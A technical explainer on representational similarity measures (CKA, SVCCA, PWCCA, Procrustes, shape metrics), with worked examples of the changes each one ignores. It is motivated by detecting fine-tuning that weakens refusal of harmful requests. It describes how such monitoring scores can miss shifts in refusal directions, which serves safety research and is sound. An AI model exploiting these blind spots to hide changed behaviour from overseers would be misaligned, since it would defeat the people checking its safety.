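# Comparing CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes and Shape Metrics: What Each Ignores and Which Could Detect a Small Behavioural Shift

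## What is compared when two models are compared

Representational similarity measures compare neural networks by their internal activity. A researcher feeds the same inputs to two networks, records the numbers each computes at some intermediate stage, and reduces the two records to a single score. The best-known measures are canonical correlation analysis and its variant SVCCA, centred kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes distance, and the shape metrics, a broader family that includes Procrustes distance. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey these measures alongside functional ones, which compare only outputs. They warn that neither kind can replace the other, because networks with seemingly similar internals can still give different outputs.

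These measures are often used to compare a language model with a later version of itself. Developers take a base model and train it further, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). The fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the base model and started from the same weights. Here "base" just means the model before the further training, which may already be a chat assistant.

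Further training can weaken a behaviour that nobody intended to change. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained the assistant Mistral-7B-Instruct on code, German-language summaries and science questions, none of it harmful. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 72 to 15 per cent, averaged over three orderings of those tasks.

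### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer *l* to the next, for the token at position *i*, as

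$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its values at a given layer are the model's activations there, and most comparisons between language models use them. The stream carries everything that one layer passes to the next. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers then read, so a behaviour can depend on a few directions out of several thousand.

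### Two tables with matching rows

The researcher picks a layer and a token position, often the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Each prompt then yields one vector. These vectors form the rows of an activation matrix X, which has one column per unit of the layer. Running the same prompts through the fine-tuned model and reading the same layer and position gives a second matrix Y. With 500 prompts and 4,096 units, each matrix holds about two million numbers.

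Row 17 of X and row 17 of Y belong to the same prompt, and the comparison depends on that match. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses identical tokenised prompts and subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Subtraction also requires the columns to match, but *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA to this field, requires only matching rows, so the two networks may have different numbers of columns. A base model and its fine-tuned version do have corresponding columns, since one was trained from the other, but measures designed for unrelated networks make little use of this correspondence.

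A hypothetical model with three units per layer is enough to show what data the measures use. The model refuses two harmful requests and answers two ordinary ones.

| Prompt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: English, refused | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| B: German, refused | −18 | 2 | 4 |
| C: English, answered | 21 | 1 | −1 |
| D: German, answered | −17 | −1 | 1 |

Many measures first centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean. The means here are 2, 1.5 and 2, so prompt A becomes (20, 2.5, 2). Centring discards the average position of the prompts and keeps only how they differ from one another.

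The variance of a column is the average squared distance of its entries from their mean. Unit 1 has a variance of 380.5, unit 2 of 3.25 and unit 3 of 4.5, so nearly all the spread in this matrix reflects the language of the prompt. Variance can also be measured along directions that combine several units. The first principal component is the direction along which the prompts vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In the example, the first component lies almost exactly along unit 1 and accounts for about 98 per cent of the total variance.

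A similarity index turns X and Y into one number, with 1 meaning that the two matrices are identical up to whatever the index ignores. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) aptly describes CKA as a population-level statistic, since the score applies to the whole set of prompts rather than to any single prompt. A score of 1 does not by itself show that a representation is unchanged, because an index may ignore some changes altogether, however large, and may give others so little weight that they disappear in rounding. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which tracks CKA layer by layer, treats a value of 1 as a sign that fine-tuning left the layer's representation unchanged, which needs this qualification.

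The weighting problem arises because, as Kornblith and colleagues note, distances between inputs depend mainly on the large principal components. In the example, the squared distance between the two refused prompts, A and B, is 1,604 because they are in different languages. The squared distance between A and C, which share a language although only A is refused, is 35. A measure built on such distances would mostly reflect whether the two models represent the difference between English and German similarly.

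### Directions and the difference in means

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. An activation's coordinate along a direction is the dot product of the two vectors. Interpretability researchers care about directions whose coordinate tracks or controls some behaviour.

The simplest way to find one is the difference in means. For refusal, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) averages the activations over prompts the model refused, averages them over prompts it did not refuse, and subtracts the second average from the first. In the invented model:

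- The mean over the refused prompts A and B is (2, 3, 4).
- The mean over the answered prompts C and D is (2, 0, 0).
- The difference is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8).

Prompt language cancels out because each group contains one English and one German prompt. The refused prompts have coordinates 5.6 and 4.4 along the new direction, and the answered prompts have −0.2 and 0.2. This direction separates the two groups perfectly but accounts for only 1.7 per cent of the total variance.

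The two groups can be chosen by the type of instruction or by whether the model refused. Arditi and colleagues used the first method, contrasting 128 harmful with 128 harmless instructions for training. The two methods should give similar results for a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, but the results may differ for a model that refuses only some. The length of the difference is also informative because it is the distance between the two group averages.

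This method became popular after Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that, in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing one such direction stopped the models refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But later work, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), has found distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

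### Five ways to change a little and matter a lot

If a behaviour can depend on one direction among thousands, fine-tuning can reverse the behaviour and leave almost everything else unchanged. A similarity score may not show such a change. *PRISM* (2026) measured a CKA of about 1.0 at every layer between a model before and after a round of reinforcement learning, even though the training raised benchmark results.

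The answer depends on what kind of change has taken place. Accounts of lost refusal classify the changes differently. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for example, distinguishes harmful prompts drifting out of the region tied to refusal from changes in that region's geometry. A more mechanical list is more useful for judging similarity measures, and it applies to any behaviour with a direction. Suppose the later layers of the invented model produce a refusal whenever the coordinate along the refusal direction exceeds 2.5. Fine-tuning might then do any of the following.

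| Change | Refused before (A, B) | Answered before (C, D) | Elsewhere in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6, 4.4 | −0.2, 0.2 | no change |
| Scrambled | 5.6, 0.2 | −0.2, 4.4 | no change |
| Amplified, here doubled | 11.2, 8.8 | −0.4, 0.4 | no change |
| Moved to another axis | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | the four old values appear along a perpendicular axis |
| Newly added for some prompts | 5.6, 4.4 | −0.2, 0.2 | a new axis has the value 6 on B and 0 on the rest |
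| Constant shift, here −5 | 0.6, −0.6 | −5.2, −4.8 | no change |

Scrambling a direction assigns its values to the wrong prompts. The four values are the same as before, but the model now refuses an innocent German request and answers a harmful one. This is a limiting case more than a realistic example of fine-tuning. It is useful because it severely damages the behaviour without changing the variance along the direction.

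Amplification multiplies the coordinate by a constant, and a constant below 1 shrinks it. Doubling the coordinate would not change whether the model refuses the four prompts in the table, but it would push a borderline request with a coordinate of 1.5 over the threshold, so the model would start refusing requests it used to answer. Shrinkage has the opposite effect. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral experiment, the length of the difference in means fell from 2.89 to 2.08 as refusals declined. Amplification can also extend beyond a single coordinate. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found larger activations in the chat model, including for representations that the two versions share.

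When a direction moves, the same information is encoded along a different axis. The effect on behaviour depends on the later layers. Refusal is lost if they still use the old axis, but if training has adjusted them to match the new one, only the internal representation changes. Movement seems to be common. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the refusal direction at successive checkpoints of instruction fine-tuning in three models and found a steady drift in all of them, fastest near the start. In the Mistral experiment, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.737, an angle of a little over 42 degrees, and the direction had also shrunk. Directions can move under reinforcement learning too. *Beyond Fixed Directions* points out that the training method it studies updates all the parameters, so a direction found beforehand is not guaranteed to stay the same.

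A new direction that only some prompts activate has no effect on the others. In the table, only the harmful German request activates it, and a later layer that subtracted the new coordinate from the refusal signal would let that request through. Minder and colleagues looked for such additions in Gemma with a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of directions for two models and identifies those that only one of them uses. Several of the directions it assigned to the chat model alone respond to particular triggers for refusal. Another responds to questions about personal experience, most strongly when they are about the model itself. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a new direction from an old one that has begun to respond to different prompts.

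A constant shift adds the same vector to the activations of every prompt. In the table, both harmful requests drop below the threshold, so the model answers every prompt. But the gaps between prompts do not change (A is still 5.8 above C), and centring removes the shift entirely.

Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour substantially. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) froze every weight of several models and used reinforcement learning to train only one added vector per layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, went from solving 0.6 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems to 73.8 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent after full training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow topic produces a similar shift unintentionally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*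 (2025) averaged the difference between fine-tuned and original activations over the opening tokens of 10,000 unrelated text samples, and the average alone was enough to identify the training topic. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed this shift, so it may be weaker in commercial chat models, whose training is broader.

A shift that is constant at one layer may not stay constant at later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) added a single trained vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked its effect through the later layers. One layer later, the shift was still nearly the same for every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average shift. It then became much less uniform, though the cosine never fell below 0.3. The shift had come to depend partly on the input, and centring does not remove that part. The exception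 is a vector added at the last layer, because no later layer can change it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such a vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, largely by making the answer more likely to open with the word "To". On the same text, the base model and the model with this vector have identical activations at every earlier layer.

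## Which changes each measure is built to ignore

Centring makes a measure ignore constant shifts. Other steps in a calculation remove other changes, and the general name for this property is invariance. In the definition that Klabunde and colleagues give, an index *s* is invariant to a set of transformations if

$$s(X, Y) = s(\varphi(X), \psi(Y))$$

for all activation matrices X and Y and any two transformations φ and ψ from the set. The two need not match. If the set contains rotations, a researcher could rotate the base model's activations one way and the fine-tuned model's another, and the score would stay the same. It follows that if fine-tuning merely turned X into a transformed copy of itself, the index gives X and Y the score it would give X and X, which is a perfect one.

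### How the classes nest

Most measures in use are built to ignore one or more of five classes of transformation. Four of these classes multiply the matrix, which mixes or stretches its columns but keeps each row matched to the same prompt.

- A permutation, X → XP, reorders the columns. It amounts to renumbering the units.
- An orthogonal transformation, X → XQ with QᵀQ = I, rotates or reflects the activations. Distances and angles between prompts stay the same. Every permutation is also an orthogonal transformation.
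- Isotropic scaling, X → aX with a > 0, multiplies all distances by *a* and keeps the angles.
- An invertible linear transformation, X → XA, allows any reversible matrix A. It includes the three classes above, and in general it preserves neither distances nor angles.
- A constant shift, which mathematicians call a translation, keeps distances but changes angles as seen from the origin. Combining it with linear transformations gives the affine transformations, the broadest class in the survey.

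An index that ignores one class also ignores every class inside it. The gap between the orthogonal and the linear class is wide, but a single extra concession closes it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that an index which ignores orthogonal transformations and also ignores the stretching of individual columns must ignore every invertible linear transformation. The reason is the singular value decomposition, which writes any invertible A as

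$$A = U S V^\top,$$

where U and V are orthogonal and S only stretches or shrinks along the axes. Every A is therefore a rotation, a stretch of single columns and another rotation (reflections included), and the index ignores each step.

In the invented model from the previous section, we could rotate the activations until the refusal direction lies along unit 3, multiply that unit's column by 0.01 and rotate back. Prompt A's refusal coordinate would fall from 5.6 to 0.056, below the threshold of 2.5, and the model would refuse nothing. An index that ignores both rotation and column-by-column scaling would still give a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues accept invariance to uniform scaling but reject invariance to scaling each column separately.

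### The measures and their conditions

Shape metrics let the researcher choose which group of transformations to ignore. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) defines the distance between X and Y as the smallest distance between X and any copy of Y transformed by a member of that group. The researcher can also whiten the activations first, which evens out the variance of different directions. A parameter α sets the amount of whitening. At α = 1 the data are only centred, and at α = 0 every direction has the same variance, so the metric ignores all invertible linear transformations.

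The table's last column lists which of the five small changes get a perfect score, whatever their size. Permutations have no column because every measure here ignores them.

| Measure | Orthogonal | Isotropic scaling | Constant shift | Invertible linear | Small changes missed by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | amplified, moved, constant shift |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the retained subspace stays the same | moved, constant shift; amplified on the same condition |
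| Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) | no | yes | yes | no | amplified, moved, constant shift |
| CKA, linear | yes | yes | yes | no | moved, constant shift |
| CKA, RBF kernel | yes | only with a suitable bandwidth rule | yes | no | moved, constant shift |
| Procrustes, unnormalised | yes | no | only with centring | no | moved; constant shift with centring |
| Procrustes, angular | yes | yes | only with centring | no | moved; constant shift with centring |
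| Shape metric, permutations only | no | no | no | no | moved, if whole units trade places |
| Shape metric, partial whitening (0 < α < 1) | yes | no | yes | no | moved, constant shift |
| Shape metric, full whitening (α = 0) | yes | yes | yes | yes | amplified, moved, constant shift |

Moving a direction to a new axis is an orthogonal transformation only if that axis was empty or its old contents move to the vacated one. If the moved values are instead added to existing ones, the transformation is no longer orthogonal, and the measures can detect it. CCA ignores shrinking a direction to a thousandth of its size, but not erasing it, because multiplying by zero is not reversible. If fine-tuning amplifies every direction equally, the change is isotropic scaling, which CKA and angular Procrustes distance also ignore.

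The last column omits scrambled and newly added directions because their effects vary from prompt to prompt, which mixing a representation's columns cannot normally reproduce. A measure may still give these directions almost no weight because they are small, even though it is not invariant to them.

PWCCA gives an amplified direction a perfect score, just as CCA does, although it looks like an exception in the table. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, designed it to give more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. They compute the weights from individual columns of one matrix, so rotating that matrix changes them. (Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive even to permutations, but each weight is a sum over all columns, so reordering the columns does not change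 it.) But if Y is an invertible linear transformation of X, such as a copy with one direction amplified, every canonical correlation equals 1, so their weighted average is also 1 whatever the weights.

SVCCA drops the components with the least variance before applying CCA, and a linear transformation can change which components survive. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) observed this in *SVCCA* with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit. CCA alone would ignore the rescaling, but SVCCA scored the layers before and after it as slightly different because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99 per cent of the variance.

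RBF CKA ignores uniform scaling of the activations only if its bandwidth σ scales with them. This version of CKA measures the similarity of two prompts with a function that falls off with distance, and σ sets how fast. With a fixed σ, doubling all activations makes every pair of prompts look less alike. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so σ doubles too and the score stays the same.

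What Procrustes distance ignores depends on the preprocessing, which varies between papers. Klabunde and colleagues define it on raw activations, so it responds to constant shifts and scale. Williams and colleagues centre the data in their rotation-invariant version, so it ignores constant shifts. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, centre each matrix and divide it by its overall size, so their version ignores both. Readers have to check the preprocessing before concluding anything about shifts or scale from a small Procrustes distance.

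### The argument over linear invariance

Raghu and colleagues presented invariance to affine transformations as an advantage of their method, and Morcos and colleagues explain why: a layer's activations usually pass through an affine transformation before the network uses them. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β is a constant vector and σ is now a fixed nonlinear function. If some matrix A mixes the activations and the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W, then

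$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW,$$

and the layer's output is the same as before. On this view A is a difference in bookkeeping, and a good index should ignore it.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that the choice among such versions affects training. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching some directions and shrinking others changes what a network learns, especially if training stops early. Rotating the activations leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged, provided the network's starting weights have no preferred direction. This is their main argument for stopping at orthogonal invariance.

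They also argue that scale carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, which would be odd if scale were arbitrary. In ten translation models, they found that the inputs to attention and feed-forward layers differed in how strongly individual features were scaled, and that this pattern recurred across models. CKA revealed the pattern, but CCA could not because its scores are the same before and after the scaling step.

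These points show that scale often matters, but someone comparing two particular networks might still prefer to ignore it. Theorem 1 of the same paper is harder to dismiss. Let X and Y each have *n* rows (prompts) and *p* columns (units), with *p* ≥ *n*. Suppose both have rank *n*, meaning that no prompt's activations are a linear combination of the others'. Then any index *s* that ignores invertible linear transformations satisfies s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

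The proof constructs a matrix that turns X into Y.

1. The *n* rows of X cover *n* of the *p* dimensions. Add *p* − *n* further rows that span the rest. The result, X′, is square and invertible.
2. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The top *n* rows of that equation read XA = Y.

So Y = XA for some linear transformation A, whatever the two matrices contain, and s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). Taking Z = Y gives s(X, Y) = s(Y, Y), which is a perfect score.

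Centring lowers the highest possible rank to *n* − 1, so with centred data CCA can stop distinguishing representations at *n* − 1 units rather than *n*. The invented model, with four prompts and three units, meets this threshold. Its centred activations have rank 3 both before and after scrambling, so CCA gives a score of exactly 1, although scrambling ruins the model's refusals. With 500 prompts and 4,096 units, CCA would give a perfect score when comparing the base model's activations with a table of random numbers. Under these conditions, CCA, PWCCA and the fully whitened shape metric miss all five small changes. SVCCA avoids this problem only if it keeps far fewer components than there are prompts.

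The theorem does not apply to CKA, but the usual way of estimating CKA has a milder form of the same problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that the estimate approaches 1 as the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs, even for unrelated random matrices. For two matrices that each have *n* inputs and *p* units, an approximation quoted in the paper simplifies to *p*/(*p* + *n* + 1), or about 0.89 for 500 prompts and 4,096 units. Real activations are spread much less evenly across directions than random numbers, so the inflation should be smaller, and a debiased version of CKA removes it.

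### When the two models share coordinates

These invariances were designed for comparing separately trained networks. Williams and colleagues assume that the neurons of two networks have no direct correspondence, and Morcos and colleagues recommend CCA partly for that reason. If two networks start from different random weights, unit 17 in one does not correspond to unit 17 in the other, and an index that did not allow for this would report large differences between networks that work in the same way.

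A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so every unit and every direction begins with the same role in both models, because the later weights that use it begin the same. Klabunde and colleagues recognise a similar exception for word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", where ignoring rotations makes no sense. A language model's axes rarely have such readable meanings, but its later layers still depend on them. Individual units may matter even across separate training runs. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) found that the response patterns of single units recur across networks more often than chance would predict, so they built a measure that responds to rotations.

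Suppose fine-tuning rotates a layer's activations from X to XQ but leaves the next layer's weights, W, unchanged. The next layer then computes XQW instead of XW, so the model may behave quite differently. Yet the CKA between X and XQ is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, the same scores as for identical activations.

One family of training methods works by exactly this kind of rotation. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable*, freeze a layer's original weights W₀ and learn only an orthogonal matrix R, which they apply to the layer's input *x*:

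$$z = W_0^\top R^\top x.$$

The method was run on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A measure that ignores rotations would show no difference between the inputs before and after the rotation R, although R contains everything the layer has learned. The rotations are probably small, since training starts from R = I and usually does not move far from it, but such a measure ignores rotations of any size.

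#### When the later weights follow

A rotation can also be harmless. Many current language models normalise the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides each activation vector by its overall size. A rotation does not affect that size, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ^\top)\,Q.$$

*QuaRot* (2024) uses this fact to run models at low numerical precision. It rotates the activations that pass between blocks and builds the reverse rotation into the neighbouring weights, so the output is unchanged. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a model rotated in this way gives the same output for any input. CKA and Procrustes distance correctly show no meaningful change between the original and rotated models, whereas subtracting one model's activations from the other's would be misleading.

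This holds only if the embeddings, all the layers and the final output step share the same rotation, as *ARO* (2026) explains. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean across units, which singles out one direction, so arbitrary rotations do not pass through it cleanly (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) solves this by moving the subtraction into the adjacent weights and treating what remains as RMSNorm.

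Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a coordinated rotation. The gradient does not push the weights towards it, because rotating everything together leaves the training loss unchanged. It is more plausible that a direction drifts and only some of the later weights adjust to match. A score at one layer cannot show how much the later weights have adjusted, because X and Y can be the same pair of matrices whether or not those weights change. Scores at later layers may help, since a rotation that the weights do not adjust to changes what those layers compute.

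#### Scale and constant shifts

The same reasoning applies to the other invariance classes. The next layer could compensate for an amplified refusal direction, but if its weights don't change, the model refuses more borderline requests. An index with linear invariance registers no change in either case. Isotropic scaling has a milder effect because RMSNorm cancels it at the next layer's input. But later layers still add outputs of the original size, so doubling the stream halves their relative contribution.

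Ignoring constant shifts is riskier, because fine-tuning often produces something close to one. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options, without labelling the options as either. The trained model could then report whether it was risky or safe. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They then examined the vector this addition contributed at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In this task and two others, nearly all the vectors lay along a single line.

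Wang and colleagues then replaced LoRA with a single trained vector, which they added to an MLP's output at the last token before the answer. It did at least as well as LoRA on the test of self-description. Where the vector is added, the change is a constant shift, so a centred measure would give a score of exactly 1 even though the model now describes itself differently. Centring might not remove all of the LoRA version's change, because its vectors could differ in length from prompt to prompt.

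The framework of Williams and colleagues also allows a measure with no invariances. Any group of orthogonal transformations gives a true distance, and the smallest group, which contains only the transformation that does nothing, gives the plain Euclidean distance between X and Y. They reject this distance for separately trained networks because renumbering the units would make identical networks look far apart, but that objection is much weaker when one model was derived from the other. The distance registers all five small changes. However, it adds up all differences regardless of their importance, so a large harmless change can obscure a small one that alters refusals, and the coordinated rotation in *QuaRot* would put two models with identical outputs far apart.

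## How SVCCA, CKA, Procrustes and shape distances are computed

Most of these measures use the singular value decomposition, but they differ in how they process the activations beforehand and how they combine the results. The table below uses only four prompts and two units, so that each calculation can be followed by hand. Unit 1 tracks the language of the prompt and unit 2 tracks refusal. The hypothetical model refuses whenever unit 2 is positive. Fine-tuning has tripled unit 2's activations and changed nothing else.

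| Prompt | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, refused | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| English, answered | 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| German, refused | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| German, answered | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The model refuses the same two prompts before and after. Every column has a mean of zero, so centring has no effect here. Unit 1 is uncorrelated with unit 2, both within each model and across the two, which keeps the matrix products simple:

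$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&36\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two matrices show that refusal accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in the base model (4 of 20) and 69 per cent in the fine-tuned one (36 of 52). The third, XᵀY, has singular values 16 and 12. Two matrix norms recur throughout. The Frobenius norm, ‖A‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the nuclear norm, ‖A‖_*, is the sum of the singular values. For XᵀY these are 20 and 28.

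### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the prompts. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The second is the strongest correlation available to a new pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. No search is necessary, because Kornblith and colleagues give a direct method:

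1. Centre the columns of both matrices.
2. Find an orthonormal basis for the columns of each, that is, a set of perpendicular unit vectors with the same span. Call these Q_X and Q_Y.
3. Compute the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. These are the canonical correlations.
4. Average them, or average their squares:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_*}{p}, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p}.$$

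Step 2 discards all information about size, which is why CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation. In the example, dividing each column by its length gives (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½) for both models. The bases are identical, so both correlations are 1 and CCA gives a perfect score.

Before running CCA, SVCCA takes the singular value decomposition of each centred matrix and keeps only the largest principal components, usually enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance. It then averages the CCA correlations over the smaller of the two retained sets. Raghu and colleagues truncate on the grounds that many low-variance directions are noise. In an image classifier with a 512-unit layer, the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. That is good evidence about classification accuracy, but a rarely used behaviour could still depend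 on a low-variance direction. In the three-unit model from the first section, a 95 per cent threshold would keep only the language component and drop refusal.

The SVCCA score can depend on the variance threshold. In this example, the largest component of X is language (80 per cent of the variance) and the largest component of Y is refusal (69 per cent). If a researcher keeps one component from each model, SVCCA correlates language with refusal and returns 0. At the usual threshold of 99 per cent, SVCCA keeps both components of each model and returns 1. At 75 per cent, it keeps one component of X and two of Y, and still returns 1 because the two from Y include language.

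PWCCA keeps all the correlations but weights them. Morcos and colleagues take the canonical variables h₁, h₂ and so on, which are the weighted sums of X's columns that CCA has found, each with one entry per prompt. They make these exactly perpendicular and of unit length with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, to remove small numerical errors, and then measure how much of X each one accounts for:

$$w_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|, \qquad \mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

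where x_j is the *j*-th column of X. In the example the weights are 4 for language and 2 for refusal, or two thirds and one third. Both correlations are 1, so the score is 1 too.

The weights come from only one of the models, so the order of the arguments matters. Weights based on Y would be 4 and 6. If the refusal correlation were 0 instead of 1, PWCCA would be 0.67 with the base model's weights and 0.40 with the fine-tuned model's. Kornblith and colleagues remove the dependence on order by adding the scores from the two orders. Anyone reporting a single PWCCA score should say which model supplied the weights.

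### From HSIC to CKA

CKA compares the prompts with one another inside each model, which gives one table of similarities per model, and then compares the two tables. With a linear kernel, the base model's table is K_X = XXᵀ, whose entry for two prompts is the dot product of their activations. In the example, the two English prompts have a dot product of 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3 in the base model and 2·2 + 3·(−3) = −5 in the fine-tuned one, and the angle between their activations grows from 53 to 113 degrees.

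The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how well two such tables agree. Its usual estimator is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K_X,K_Y)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H),\qquad H = I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where *n* is the number of prompts and H does the centring. The trace multiplies the centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. For linear kernels and centred data this sum has a second form,

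$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\|Y^\top X\|_F^2,$$

so comparing every pair of prompts gives the same number as taking the dot product of every column of X with every column of Y, squaring and adding up. HSIC grows with the size of the activations. Dividing by each model's HSIC with itself removes this dependence and gives CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K_X,K_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K_X,K_X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K_Y,K_Y)}}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

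The last expression is for the linear kernel and requires no matrix decomposition. In the example it is

$$\frac{16^2+12^2}{\sqrt{16^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{16^2+36^2}}=\frac{400}{\sqrt{272\cdot 1552}}\approx 0.62.$$

CKA is also the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector. That angle is 52 degrees here.

Kornblith and colleagues show exactly how CKA relates to CCA. Let u_i be the *i*-th principal component of X as a unit vector with one entry per prompt, and λ_i its sum of squares. Let v_j and μ_j be the same for Y. Then

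$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Both formulas add up the same overlaps between components, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of its two components. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) likewise describes CKA as CCA with extra eigenvalue terms. In the example, the overlaps are perfect, and CKA falls below 1 only because the variances have changed.

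#### The RBF kernel

The RBF version replaces the dot product with

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where x_i and x_j are now the activations for two prompts. The rest of the calculation stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues tried setting σ to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the median distance between inputs and found that RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

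The median distance in the example is 4 for the base model and 6 for the fine-tuned one, and the three settings of σ, from smallest to largest, give scores of 0.999, 0.84 and 0.64. When σ is small, each prompt is similar only to itself, so both similarity tables are close to the identity matrix and match almost perfectly regardless of how the models represent the prompts. As σ grows, the score approaches the linear CKA value of 0.62.

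#### Several measures under one name

A score labelled "CKA" may come from any of several calculations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, 2024) examined the code behind five papers and needed 12 names to tell the versions of CKA apart. The versions differ in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC and the final transformation of the score. They gave widely varying results on the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converts one into another.

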